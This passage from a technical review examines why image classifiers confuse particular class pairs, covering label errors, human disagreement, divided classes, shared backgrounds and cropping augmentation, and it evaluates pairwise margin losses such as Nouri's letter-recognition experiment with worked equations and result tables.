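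$$J_{ij} = \frac{|S_i \cap S_j|}{|S_i \cup S_j|}$$

If channels 1 to 4 are the most active for a cat picture and channels 3 to 6 for a dog picture, the pictures share two of six channels, so their similarity is 0.33. The tool averages this over pictures to get a similarity for each pair of classes at each layer. It also clusters the pictures within a class.

Using 20 pictures per class, Rahat-uz-Zaman and colleagues found that InceptionV3, an image network trained on ImageNet, split the ox class into muskoxen and bulls, and the bison class into animals in cold and hot surroundings. They also removed up to 74% of the channels in one late layer, and the network's score on 50,000 validation pictures fell only from 0.500 to 0.498. Many channels in a layer can be active without being necessary for the network's performance, which is another reason not to equate what a layer contains with what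 the network uses.

Nine graduate students also picked a confusing picture and traced it backwards through the network until the confusion became less pronounced. All nine identified a similar range of later layers and suggested that retraining them might help. Their agreement shows that people read the tool consistently, but nobody retrained the layers to check whether they caused the errors.

In *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions*, Mikriukov, Schwalbe and Bade (2023) look for a list of channel weights $v$ for each kind of object in each picture. They choose the weights so that the weighted sum of the layer's feature maps, $\sum_k v_k f_k(x)$, marks out the area that objects of that kind cover. A picture with three cars gets a single list for all three. The weights serve as an embedding of that kind of object against the picture's background. If two classes have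 similar weights, the layer represents them in similar ways.

They clustered these embeddings for 19 kinds of object from COCO and measured the purity of the clusters, which would be 1 if no cluster mixed classes:

| Network | Task | Middle layer | Deep layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV3 | Classification | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| EfficientNet | Classification | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.47 |
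| ViT | Classification | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| SWIN | Classification | – | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| YOLOv5 | Object detection | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| DETR | Object detection | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.22 |

Purity was highest at the last layer tested in the four classifiers but peaked earlier in the two object detectors, so the last layer isn't always the best place to look for class structure. These figures don't directly measure how well the classifiers separate the ImageNet classes they were trained on. Mikriukov and colleagues also didn't compare the mixing of classes with the networks' errors.

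The embeddings from both detectors also showed separate subgroups for nearby, mid-distance and distant cars, while those from the classifiers showed only the first two. All six networks separated cars, trucks and buses poorly. In the mixed clusters, Mikriukov and colleagues found that the same region of an image sometimes had labels from more than one class, and that the truck class included vans, pickups and semi-trailers.

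## Is the confusion caused by the labels, the data or the network?

A mixed region shows that a network hasn't separated two classes, which can happen for many reasons. A label may be wrong, or two labels may both be right for the same picture. The pictures may lack the detail needed to tell the classes apart. One class may contain several kinds of picture, or two classes may share a background. The training procedure may have pushed the classes together, or the network may not have learned a feature that separates them. Each cause needs a different remedy. For example, a new loss function can't correct a wrong label, and may only train the network to reproduce it.

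### The lowest possible error

The *irreducible error* is the error that remains for the best possible classifier. If 90% of all pictures that look exactly like a given one show cats and 10% show dogs, the best guess is "cat", which is wrong 10% of the time. Averaging over all pictures gives

$$R^* = \mathbb{E}_x\big[1 - \max_y p(y \mid x)\big] ,$$

where $p(y \mid x)$ is the probability that picture $x$ has label $y$. Both noisy labels and missing information can raise this error, as Renggli, Rimanic and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Feasibility Study via Data Quality Analysis for ML*, explain. Replacing 30% of the labels in a perfectly predictable ten-class dataset with random ones would raise it from 0 to 0.27, because a tenth of the random labels would be right by luck.

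Nobody knows the true probabilities, but Cover and Hart showed in 1967 that nearest neighbours give bounds on the irreducible error. Take a picture with a cat probability of 0.9. With unlimited data, its nearest neighbour is practically identical and also has a cat probability of 0.9. Copying the neighbour's label fails when the two labels differ, which has a probability of $0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.18$. In general, if the best rule for two classes is wrong with probability $e$ at some point, copying is wrong with probability $2e(1-e)$. This is never less than $e$ or more than $2e$, so the nearest-neighbour error lies between the lowest possible error and twice that. For $C$ classes, a nearest-neighbour error of $R_{NN}$ implies that

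$$\frac{R_{NN}}{1+\sqrt{1-\frac{C\,R_{NN}}{C-1}}} \;\le\; R^* \;\le\; R_{NN} .$$

With two classes and a nearest-neighbour error of 0.18, the irreducible error is between 0.10 and 0.18.

Real datasets are finite, and the amount of data needed for a good estimate grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. People therefore usually make the estimate in an embedding, which introduces another problem. An embedding can discard information but can't add any, so the irreducible error can only stay the same or rise. If an embedding ignored colour, red and green apples would have an irreducible error of up to 0.5 there, even though anyone could tell them apart in the pictures. In Renggli and colleagues' terms, an estimate based on the lower bound is the sum of four parts:

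$$\text{estimate} = R^* + \text{loss from the embedding} + \text{excess from finite data} - \text{slack in the bound}$$

None of the last three can be measured in practice. Renggli and colleagues reduce the problem by repeating the estimate in many embeddings and taking the lowest value. *Deterministic Bounds on Accuracy and Stability of Metric-Space Regression and Classification* (2026) points out that whether an embedding preserves the distances between inputs doesn't by itself determine how accurately anyone can predict the labels.

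The embedding of the network under investigation is the worst choice for judging the data. After neural collapse, the training picture nearest to a new picture almost always belongs to the class with the nearest mean, which is the class the network predicts. The nearest-neighbour error is then close to the network's own error and doesn't show whether a better network could do well on the same pictures.

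### Wrong labels

Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) report the most thorough check so far of ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*. They trained seven annotators to mark every object from the 1,000 classes that a viewer would notice immediately. About 12% of the original labels were wrong. One picture labelled "pier", for example, showed a suspension bridge and a cliff. The 12% includes the 3.8% of pictures that contained no object from any of the classes.

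Wrong labels are much more common among a classifier's errors than in the dataset as a whole. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) used the new annotations to check the pictures that classifiers got wrong. Among the pictures that one ResNet-50 misclassified, 28% had a wrong label. Among those that all 66 tested networks misclassified, the share was 61%, or 69% according to an older relabelling. Only 204 of the pictures that all 66 misclassified (11%) showed a single, correctly labelled object and no other class that any of the networks had predicted. Someone who studies a classifier's weaknesses through the pictures that other networks also get wrong may therefore be studying mostly labelling mistakes.

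Labelling mistakes matter especially for confused pairs because people don't make them at random. In a version of CIFAR-10 that Renggli and colleagues used, individual annotators mislabelled 17% to 18% of the pictures, and the rate for the most affected pair of classes was 23%. A confusion matrix based on such labels would show a confused pair even for a perfect classifier.

One way to test the labels is to have people relabel the pictures without seeing the original labels. This should include some pictures that the network seemed to get right, because a prediction can match a wrong label. Guo's results for ImageNet-Hard, a set of pictures that an earlier model had failed to classify, show how much including them can matter. In the half taken from ImageNet, accepting the new labels alongside the old ones raised the best model's accuracy from 62.5% to 70.5%. Accepting only the new labels,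 on the pictures that had any, raised it from 64.3% to 65.3%, because 26% of the model's former errors now counted as correct but 13% of its former correct answers now counted as errors.

AI models can do part of this work. Guo asked Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol to judge labels and flagged those that both rejected. Among ImageNet pictures that classifiers often got wrong, 86% of the flagged labels were wrong, and these made up 68% of all the wrong labels. But on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because they fool classifiers, the two models found only one of the 14 wrong labels that a human annotator had identified.

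### What human disagreement reveals

If people can't agree on the label, the network may not be at fault. Singh and Pakrashi (2026), in *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, compared people with eight networks on the 10,000 test pictures of CIFAR-10, each labelled by about 50 people:

| | All eight networks agree | Networks disagree |
|---|---|---|
| All people agree | 33.1% | 2.6% |
| People disagree | 50.4% | 13.9% |

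People disagreed on 64.4% of the pictures, mostly about related pairs such as cat and dog or deer and horse. This figure overstates how much of CIFAR-10 is ambiguous, because one dissenting vote was enough to count as disagreement. If each person clicked the wrong button 1% of the time, about 40% of unambiguous pictures would have at least one dissenting vote. According to Guo, the most common answer differed from the official label for only 0.8% of the pictures. The size of the minority is therefore a better measure of ambiguity than whether there is one.

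The 2.6% of pictures on which only the networks disagreed are the best place to look for network faults, since people found them easy. When only people disagreed, the networks nearly always gave the official answer, and a majority of networks was wrong on only eight of 5,044 pictures. On a set of facial expressions, which are harder to label, a majority was wrong on 9% of the pictures where only people disagreed and on 36% of those where people and networks both disagreed.

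A network's own uncertainty is a poor substitute for asking people. On CIFAR-10, its rank correlation with human disagreement was only 0.24 to 0.35.

Disagreement between labelers doesn't by itself show whether the categories overlap or the pictures lack detail. If the categories overlap, both labels can be correct however sharp the picture is. Amazon's routers, for example, were also networking products. In a blurred picture of a cat or a dog, only one label is correct, but the picture may not show which. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that persistent disagreement among experts often comes from ambiguity in the concept itself.

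Asking annotators about each class separately can help to distinguish these cases. In *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026), annotators answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each possible digit in a picture. If many people answered "yes" to two classes, that would suggest that the categories overlap, while "unsure" for both would suggest that the picture lacks detail. The study used these answers to create training labels that express uncertainty, so this diagnostic use is untested.

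Whether a picture has enough detail to tell two classes apart also depends on the viewer's expertise. One ImageNet photograph labelled "Saharan horned viper" actually showed a sidewinder, a snake that most people can't distinguish from it. Volkov and colleagues identified the snake by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah, but an expert might have seen the difference from the picture alone. If experts shown a sharper version of a picture agree and experts shown the original don't, the original's resolution is the problem. It is also worth asking each person twice, because people in GRAPHIC's human study often changed their answers about the same child's photograph.

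### One label for several kinds of picture

*Interpretable ML for Imbalanced Data* (Dablain, Bellinger and colleagues, 2022) uses the neighbours of each picture's embedding to sort the pictures in each class into four types: safe ones surrounded by their own class, border cases, rare subgroups and outliers. A rare subgroup needs more examples of the same kind, but an outlier may be mislabelled.

More recently, Lampel, Klein and Sager (2026), in *PROTOSEAM*, found evidence of divided classes throughout ImageNet. The hard disk class, for example, formed two clusters, one of disks inside computers and one of portable disks. They had developed a training method that gives each class $c$ a single learned centre, $s_c$, and minimises

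$$\frac{\rho}{2m}\sum_x \lVert h(x)-s_{y(x)} \rVert^2 + \frac{1}{C}\sum_c L(z_c, c) + \rho \sum_{i<j} e^{-2\lVert s_i - s_j\rVert} .$$

The first term pulls the embeddings of the $m$ training pictures towards the centres of their classes, $s_{y(x)}$. In the second, $L$ is the classification loss of the last layer at $z_c$, a random point near the centre of class $c$. The last layer therefore trains on random points instead of real embeddings, and its loss has no direct effect on the earlier layers. The final term pushes the centres apart, and $\rho$ sets the strength of the pull and the push. After training, the centres are no longer needed and the network runs as usual.

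| Dataset | Network | Ordinary training | ProtoSeam | Ordinary training with the pull and push added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-8 | 94.9% | 95.5% | 95.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-8 | 76.8% | 78.3% | 78.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | Vision transformer | 65.9% | 70.5% | 71.1% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Vision transformer | 47.0% | 53.9% | 51.7% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-34 | 73.2% | 71.3% | – |
| 294 ImageNet classes | ResNet-34 | 85.8% | 86.6% | – |

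Most of the improvement on the smaller datasets came from the pull and the push, not from training the last layer on random points. On CIFAR-100, the ResNet-8's test embeddings formed much tighter classes, with the Fisher ratio rising from 1.17 to 3.71, but the share of test images closest to the wrong class mean fell only from 23.2% to 22.7%.

On the full ImageNet, the method did worse than ordinary training. Lampel and colleagues suspected that many classes didn't fit around a single centre, and tested each class as follows:

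1. Take 150 training pictures and measure how far each embedding is from the class mean.
2. Divide these distances by their median, then fit both a single bell curve and a mixture of two to them.
3. Count the class as divided if the smaller of the two curves covers at least 15% of the pictures and their centres are at least two standard deviations apart.

By this criterion, 706 of the 1,000 classes had a second cluster. The last row of the table covers the other 294, on which ProtoSeam did slightly better than ordinary training.

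The figure of 706 is uncertain because the criterion uses distance from the mean but ignores direction. In the earlier example with cats at around −5 and 5, both groups are equally far from the mean, so the criterion would miss them. It could also count a single dense group surrounded by widely scattered points as two clusters. The only way to be sure is to look at the pictures, as Lampel and colleagues did for hard disks.

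The ImageNet results also don't prove that divided classes caused the drop in accuracy. Choosing among 294 classes is easier than choosing among 1,000, so a fair comparison would use 294 randomly chosen classes or 294 of the divided ones. Lampel and colleagues suggest giving divided classes more than one centre, but haven't tested this. Ordinary classifiers don't force each class to cluster around one centre, and they often handle divided classes well, as they did with bicycles and dogs in the study of k\* values.

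### Shared backgrounds

A network may recognise a class partly by what surrounds it, and then confuse it with other things found in the same place. Concept-based explanations try to reveal this by breaking a network's decision down into recognisable parts, such as wheels or fingers. Each concept is a direction in the space of a layer's outputs. The distinctiveness of two concepts with directions $v_i$ and $v_j$ is

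$$1 - \frac{v_i \cdot v_j}{\lVert v_i \rVert \lVert v_j \rVert} ,$$

which is 0 if they point the same way and 1 if they are perpendicular. For (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), it is 0.4.

Amjad, Seitz and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Confusion Trends in Concept-based XAI for Multi-Label Classification*, compared these explanations with confusion between the 20 most common kinds of object in COCO. For each of two networks, they chose one good and one poor version from the same training run. These are the results for the label "person":

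| Network | Accuracy over all labels | Distinctiveness | Confusion score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, good version | 82.9% | 0.76 | 0.09 |
| ResNet-50, poor version | 58.2% | 0.48 | 0.26 |
| VGG-16, good version | 84.3% | 0.71 | 0.12 |
| VGG-16, poor version | 52.9% | 0.43 | 0.28 |

Confusion was higher when the concepts were less distinct, but this is weak evidence of a causal link because the table covers only one label and four versions, and the poor versions were worse in every respect. Amjad and colleagues also measured how often the explanations relied on irrelevant concepts, using their subjective judgement of which were relevant. For "person" in the good ResNet-50, this error is 0.20 in one of their tables and 0.73 in another.

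The explanations for "tennis racket" often highlighted the player. In pictures from a railway dataset, people nearly always stood near platforms or stairs, and the explanations for "person" heavily highlighted these surroundings. The network might therefore miss a person in the middle of the track, a serious error that its 96% accuracy doesn't reflect.

To check, someone would have to paste the same people onto different backgrounds and compare the predictions. Cropping is a cruder version of this test. When Volkov and colleagues cut out every annotated object, the accuracy of EVA-02, a strong ImageNet classifier, fell from 91% to 58%. Many of these objects were tiny, but accuracy still fell to 81% when the test used only the largest object from each picture. The surroundings clearly help, although classifiers trained on whole pictures may also do worse on tight crops for other reasons.

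### Confusion created by training

Most image classifiers train on randomly altered pictures, a practice called data augmentation. The most common alteration cuts out a random part of the picture and enlarges it. By default, the part can be as small as 8% of the original. Cropping usually improves accuracy, but a small crop of a car may show only a wheel. The network then learns to call wheels cars, and its accuracy on the "wheel" class falls.

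Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation*, studied this effect by training ResNet-50 on ImageNet with different minimum crop sizes. Accuracy on barn spiders was 63% with a minimum crop size of 70%, but 47% with the default minimum. Overskirts and academic gowns were also among the classes with the largest drops in accuracy.

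Much of the apparent loss of accuracy came from the labels. In the 50 classes that lost the most, average accuracy fell by about 5 percentage points with the original labels, but by only 1 point when any label that people had accepted for the picture counted as correct. For barn spiders, the default setting was the best by the second measure. In the annotations, 15% of the pictures had more than one label. Volkov and colleagues have since found multiple labels for 33%, so the original labels may explain even more of the losses.

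Kirichenko and colleagues then sorted the confusions in the most affected classes, leaving out animals because their labels are especially unreliable. They used the similarity of the class names' meanings and the label overlap, which is the share of one class's pictures that also have the other label:

| Type of confusion | Share | Similar meaning | Example | Label overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
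| Fine-grained | 53% | Yes | Frying pan and wok | 9% |
| Appearing together | 21% | Varies | Sandbar and seashore | 64% |
| Ambiguous | 16% | Yes | "Sunglass" and "sunglasses" | 87% |
| Unrelated | 10% | No | Bath towel and pillow | None |

Confusing "sunglass" with "sunglasses" isn't really a mistake, and the minimum crop size only changes which name the network tends to predict. The network confused towels with pillows, which is a real error, only when cropping was strong.

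An earlier attempt to solve the problem turned off random cropping for the classes that lost accuracy, but this made things worse. In the wheel example, uncropped wheel pictures don't help if the network still sees cropped cars that look like wheels. Kirichenko and colleagues instead used milder cropping for the 50 classes, such as "car", that the network had begun to predict wrongly more often. For each class, they chose the crop size that gave the fewest errors, counting both pictures wrongly given that label and pictures of that class given another label.

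| Cropping | All classes | 50 most affected | Other 950 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong for every class | 76.79% | 53.93% | 77.99% |
| Milder for every class | 74.65% | 59.11% | 75.47% |
| None for the classes that lost accuracy | 76.11% | 43.02% | 77.85% |
| Milder for the 50 classes predicted too often | 76.68% | 56.34% | 77.75% |

Changing the cropping for a few classes recovered almost half of the lost accuracy and lowered overall accuracy by only 0.11 points. This is good evidence that cropping caused part of the confusion, because the change reduced errors in other classes. The gain may be slightly inflated, since the same validation pictures were used to choose the crop sizes and to measure the results.

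### Features that the network missed

If another classifier can separate two classes using the same pictures, the pictures must contain enough information to tell them apart. The error of the best existing classifier is therefore a practical upper limit on the irreducible error. Renggli and colleagues list a classifier with an error of 6.5% on CIFAR-100, a figure from 2020 or earlier. The ResNet-50 in the GRAPHIC study was wrong on about 30% of pictures, so at least three quarters of its errors were probably avoidable.

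Guo provides a similar check that also rules out wrong labels. Among the ImageNet pictures that at least 50 of the 66 networks got wrong, 444 showed only the labelled class according to both relabellings. A separate group of 36 models was right on 44% of these, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. Many of these pictures therefore contain enough information to identify the class.

In the table below, "experiment" means that at least one of the studies above tried the test or remedy on image classifiers. "Reasoning" means that none of them did, although other researchers may have.

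| Cause | Test | Remedy | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | Relabel both errors and apparent successes without showing the old labels | Correct the labels | Experiment for both |
| Overlapping categories | Allow several labels and count how often both apply | Merge the classes or accept either answer | Experiment for the test and for accepting either answer, reasoning for merging |
| Missing detail | See whether experts agree more when they have a sharper picture | Collect better pictures or let the classifier answer "unsure" | Reasoning for both |
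| Several kinds of picture in one class | Cluster the embeddings of one class and look at the pictures | Add examples of rare groups or give the class several centres | Experiment for the test, reasoning for the remedy |
| Shared backgrounds | Change only the background and compare predictions | Collect each class against varied backgrounds | Reasoning for both |
| Training choices | Retrain with one setting changed | Adjust the setting for the classes predicted too often | Experiment for both |
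| Missed features | See whether another classifier separates the same held-out pictures | Change the network, the loss or the training data | Experiment for both |

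## Does pushing confused pairs apart in the loss reduce their errors?

If the labels are right and the pictures contain enough information to tell two classes apart, the network may separate them better if the loss puts more weight on doing so. For example, a modified loss can penalise a cat picture when its cat and dog scores are too close, but not when its cat and truck scores are.

### From one margin to a margin for each pair

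A *margin* is the amount by which an input's score for its true class must exceed its score for a rival class. One way to build margins into the cross-entropy loss is to raise the rivals' scores before calculating it:

$$L = -\log \frac{e^{s_y}}{e^{s_y} + \sum_{c \neq y} e^{s_c + M_{yc}}}$$

Here $y$ is the true class and $M_{yc}$ is the margin between it and class $c$. The cat from the first example, with scores of 5 for cat, 3 for dog and −1 for truck, had a loss of 0.13. A margin of 1 against dog raises the loss to 0.32, so training pushes harder to widen the gap between the cat and dog scores. The same margin against truck leaves the loss at 0.13.

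Early margin losses for face recognition, such as CosFace and ArcFace, used the same margin for every class. AdaptiveFace (2019) learned a separate margin for each class, because face datasets contain many photographs of some people and few of others. A margin set for each pair of classes can be large for cats and dogs and zero for cats and trucks.

Cross-entropy already pushes confused classes apart to some extent for each picture. Its gradient with respect to a wrong class's score equals the probability the model gives that class, which is 0.12 for dog and 0.002 for truck in this example. To be useful, a margin for each pair has to improve on this weighting.

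### Confusion-Adaptive Margin Learning

Nouri (2026), in *Confusion-Adaptive Margin Learning for Handwritten Letter Recognition*, tested pair margins on EMNIST Letters, a dataset of handwritten letters in 26 classes. The experiment is small, but it keeps the search for confused pairs separate from the final test:

1. **Split the data.** Of the 124,800 training pictures, 106,080 form a core set, 6,240 a discovery set and 12,480 a validation set. The 20,800 official test pictures stay untouched until the end.
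2. **Train a pilot network** on the core set for five epochs. It classified 95.3% of the discovery set correctly.
3. **Measure confusion** on the discovery set. If $n_{ij}$ is the number of pictures of letter $i$ that the pilot labels as $j$, and $N_i$ is the number of pictures of letter $i$, the symmetric confusion rate is

$$r_{ij} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{n_{ij}}{N_i} + \frac{n_{ji}}{N_j}\right).$$

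4. **Choose the pairs.** Drop any pair with fewer than five errors and keep the eight with the highest rates. Each pair's weight $a_{ij}$ is its rate divided by the highest rate.
5. **Train two final networks** on the core and discovery sets combined, one with the extra penalty and one without. The validation set determines which epoch's version of each network to keep.

The pilot labelled 38 of 240 I's as L and 66 of 240 L's as I, a combined rate of 0.217. This was the highest rate among the eight pairs, so I/L has a weight of 1. G/Q has the next highest weight, 0.37, and the other six pairs have weights below 0.1.

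The penalty uses the cosine of the angle between a picture's embedding $h$ and the weights $w_c$ of each class, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. For a picture of class $y$ and a chosen rival $j$, it is

$$a_{yj}\,\max\!\big(0,\; m_{yj} - [\cos(h,w_y) - \cos(h,w_j)]\big), \qquad m_{yj} = 0.1 + 0.1\,a_{yj} .$$

Suppose a picture of an I has a cosine similarity of 0.60 with I, 0.52 with L and 0.30 with J. The gap between I and L is 0.08, which is 0.12 short of their 0.20 margin, so the penalty is 0.12. I/J adds no penalty because its gap of 0.30 exceeds its margin of about 0.11. For each batch, Nouri's method divides the sum of the penalties by the total weight of the batch's constraints, multiplies the result by 0.2 and adds it to the cross-entropy loss. If this picture were the only one in the batch, the total weight would be 1.07 and the method would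 add about 0.022 to the loss.

The weight affects the penalty both as a multiplier and through the margin. A picture of a U with the same gap of 0.08 to V would have a penalty of only 0.0025, about a fiftieth of the penalty for I/L. In practice, the method therefore acts mainly on I/L, somewhat on G/Q and hardly at all on the other six pairs.

The two final networks had the same design and were trained on the same pictures in the same order, with the same random alterations. The penalty is used only during training.

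### Eight fewer errors

On the test set, accuracy rose from 95.6346% to 95.6731%, and errors fell from 908 to 900. The penalty fixed 124 of the baseline's errors but introduced 116 new ones.

Nouri compared these two numbers with McNemar's test. If the two networks were equally accurate, each of the 240 changes would be as likely to be a new error as a fix, and the difference between the two counts would have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{240}$, or about 15.5. The observed difference of 8 is less than one standard deviation (p = 0.65). A significant result would have required a net gain of about 32 pictures, or 0.15 percentage points.

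The errors within each pair are more informative. The "expected" column scales the discovery errors up to the size of the test set:

| Pair | Weight | Discovery errors | Expected test errors | Baseline test errors | Test errors with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I/L | 1.00 | 104 | 347 | 344 | 334 |
| G/Q | 0.37 | 38 | 127 | 137 | 145 |
| U/V | 0.09 | 9 | 30 | 49 | 50 |
| R/V | 0.09 | 9 | 30 | 11 | 9 |
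| D/O | 0.08 | 8 | 27 | 20 | 17 |
| C/E | 0.07 | 7 | 23 | 7 | 6 |
| I/J | 0.07 | 7 | 23 | 25 | 22 |
| H/N | 0.06 | 6 | 20 | 21 | 22 |
| Total | | 188 | 627 | 614 | 605 |

The diagnosis was good, since these eight of the 325 possible letter pairs account for 68% of the baseline's errors. But the remedy removed only 1.5% of the errors in those pairs.

Nouri suggests that separating one pair may cause compensating errors elsewhere. The totals don't support this as the main explanation, because errors outside the eight pairs rose only from 294 to 295.

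I/L improved by 10 and G/Q got worse by 8, but both changes could easily be chance. If the 240 changes were spread over the pairs in proportion to their errors, about 91 would involve I/L and 36 would involve G/Q, and the standard deviations of the net changes would be about 9.5 and 6. Nouri offers another plausible explanation, that G and Q often differ only in a small tail or opening, which a penalty on the embedding of the whole picture may not address.

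Many of the I/L errors may also be unavoidable. EMNIST Letters puts the capital and small forms of each letter in the same class, and a capital I and a small l can both be a single vertical stroke. The baseline confused 344 of the 1,600 test pictures of these two letters. Having people relabel those pictures would show how many a classifier could get right at best.

A margin also affects only the training pictures that violate it. During training, the share of violated constraints fell from 23.1% to about 9%, so the penalty was zero for about 91% of them by the end. Nouri takes the fall as a sign that the penalty was active, but gives no figure for the baseline, where ordinary cross-entropy would also have widened many of the gaps. In a network with complete neural collapse, the penalty would be zero for every constraint, because with 26 classes the gap between the two cosines, measured from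 the common centre of the classes, would be about 1.04, and the largest margin here is 0.20. Even then, the network could still confuse the same classes on new pictures.

Nouri also tested both networks on ten altered versions of the test set, with changes such as rotation, blur and thicker strokes. The network trained with the penalty did better than the baseline on seven, the same on one and worse on two, but none of the differences was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. On the validation set, the baseline did better by 0.003 percentage points.

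These results come from one training run per method on one dataset, with one untuned set of constants. McNemar's test doesn't account for variation between training runs, which could easily exceed 0.04 points. The experiment also had no control that applied the same penalty to randomly chosen pairs, so even a clear improvement wouldn't have shown that the choice of pairs mattered.

### Selection noise

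The nine discovery errors between R and V would correspond to 30 on the test set, but the baseline made only 11. For C/E, it made 7 errors, compared with an expected 23.

One likely reason is selection noise. Picking the pairs with the most errors in the discovery set favours pairs whose error counts happened to be high there. If 20 pairs each cause three discovery errors on average, one or two will probably show six or more by chance, which was enough to qualify here. On new data, those pairs would tend to fall back to their usual rate.

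Longer training may also have reduced the errors. The pilot trained for five epochs, while the best version of the baseline came after 24. The pilot labelled eight R's as V and only one V as R, and longer training might have corrected this bias. The validation set could help separate the two explanations, because neither network trained on it. If both networks made few R/V errors there, the discovery count was probably bad luck. If the pilot made many and the baseline few, longer training probably solved the problem.

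Selection noise did little harm in this experiment. The eight pairs accounted for 65% of the pilot's errors on the discovery set and 68% of the baseline's errors on the test set, and the pairs with the least reliable counts had tiny weights. Selection noise would matter more on ImageNet, which has almost 500,000 pairs of classes. Using a larger discovery set would help, as would repeating the search on several random splits and keeping only the pairs found in most of them.

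### Tests with random and uniform controls

*RouteGraph-Mona* (Li, Qi and colleagues, 2026), a study of mineral photographs, includes the controls missing from Nouri's experiment. It adds small trainable modules to a large network and leaves most of the original weights fixed. Each module contains filters of three sizes and computes how much each size contributes for a given picture. Six numbers summarize these contributions for each picture, and the margin loss acts on them instead of on the embedding. The loss gives more weight to pairs that the network currently confuses, as estimated from its predicted probabilities during training.

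They compared four ways of weighting the pairs on a dataset of 2,091 pictures of seven minerals, with three runs each:

| Weights for the margin loss | Accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| No margin loss for pairs | 78.46% | 1.71 |
| Equal for all pairs | 78.30% | 2.86 |
| Random | 78.69% | 2.61 |
| From the network's confusion | 79.64% | 0.98 |

Weights based on actual confusion did best, as expected if pushing confused pairs apart reduces errors. But they beat random weights by only 0.95 percentage points, or about four of the roughly 418 test pictures, and results varied by more than that between runs. Even the difference between the full method and the original modules wasn't significant (p = 0.15).

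The study also reports that confusion errors fell by 15.3%. The average accuracies imply a fall of only about 6.5%, so the larger figure may come from a favourable run.

Applying the same losses to the image features, the test most relevant to Nouri's approach, lowered mean accuracy from 78.2% to 77.4% on this dataset and from 92.3% to 91.1% on a smaller one. Li and colleagues conclude that the benefit depends on where the margin acts. Three runs are too few to be confident of that, but they don't support the idea that pushing confused classes apart in the latent space reliably helps.

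### Larger gains when training reinforces a bias

Pair margins have produced much larger gains where a network is trained on its own predictions. *Handling Imbalanced Pseudolabels for Vision-Language Models* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) adapted CLIP to new kinds of images without human labels. CLIP predicts the labels, and training treats them as true. If CLIP tends to predict one class of a similar pair over the other, many of the labels will be wrong in the same direction, and training will reinforce the bias.

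Their margin is larger for similar classes, and also for true classes that CLIP rarely predicts with confidence. Adding it raised accuracy from 68.4% to 78.8% on satellite photographs, from 49.6% to 52.8% on textures and from 70.9% to 74.5% on flowers. These gains are far larger than Nouri's, probably because better guesses also provide better labels for the rest of training. However, the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from accounting for the similarity of a pair and how much from balancing the classes.

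Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) also focus on class balance in *Confusion-Aware Spectral Regularizer for Long-Tailed Recognition*, which studies datasets where some classes have many training pictures and others very few. They penalise the spectral norm of the confusion matrix with its correct predictions removed, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch any list of numbers. If cats and dogs are each mistaken for the other 16% of the time, with no other confusion, the norm is 0.16. If the same amount of confusion is split evenly across two pairs, cats and dogs plus trucks and buses, the norm is 0.08. The penalty therefore falls most heavily on concentrated confusion, and the method needs neither chosen pairs nor a discovery set.

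The full method also gives rare classes more weight. On an unbalanced version of ImageNet, the results were:

| Method | Frequent classes | Rare classes | All classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-entropy | 69.7% | 16.3% | 46.5% |
| Confusion penalty without extra weight for rare classes | – | – | 54.4% |
| Full method | 67.0% | 35.8% | 57.5% |

The gain is large, but much of this confusion came from a bias toward frequent classes, which other methods can also reduce. BALMS, a 2020 method that compensates for unequal class sizes, reached 54.6%, about the same as the confusion penalty without the extra weights. The classes in EMNIST Letters are equally common, so Nouri's penalty had no such bias to correct.

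### Pulling predictions together

An older method does almost the opposite. *Improving Fine-Grained Visual Classification using Pairwise Confusion* (Dubey, Gupta and colleagues, 2017) addresses datasets of very similar classes, such as bird species, with few pictures of each. If two nearly identical birds have different labels, cross-entropy pushes the network to tell them apart with high confidence. With so few examples, the network may do so by memorising an irrelevant detail, such as a branch in the background.

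Their method takes random pairs of training pictures. If the two labels differ, it adds a penalty proportional to the squared distance between the predicted probabilities:

$$\sum_c \big(p_c(x_1) - p_c(x_2)\big)^2$$

If the network gives one bird probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 for two species, and gives the other bird 0.1 and 0.9, the sum of the squared differences is 1.28. If the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3 for one bird and 0.3 and 0.7 for the other, the sum is 0.32. The cross-entropy loss still rewards correct answers, so the penalty mainly discourages extreme confidence. It applies to any two classes, so no one has to find the confused pairs first.

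With a ResNet-50, the method raised accuracy on all six datasets tested, with gains from 1.0 points on flowers to 4.6 points on a large set of birds. The paper also compares 117 dog breeds from ImageNet with random sets of 117 ImageNet classes, using the same number of pictures. Averaged over the three networks in the paper's table, the gain was 1.7 points on dogs and 0.5 on random classes, although the paper's text gives 1.45 for dogs. Dogs were harder to classify, so there were more errors to remove, but the method also removed a larger share of them (about 6%, against 2% for random classes). This is fairly good evidence that the method helps more when classes are similar.

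They found a similar contrast between CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10. That comparison is less informative because CIFAR-100's classes are more similar to each other and also have a tenth as many images each.

### Softer targets for similar classes

Later work has made this gentler approach more selective. Ordinary label smoothing takes a little probability from the true class in the training target and spreads it evenly over all classes. Both of Nouri's networks used it, spreading 5% of the probability. But for an image of a cat, an even spread gives "truck" the same probability as "dog", even though a cat looks more like a dog.

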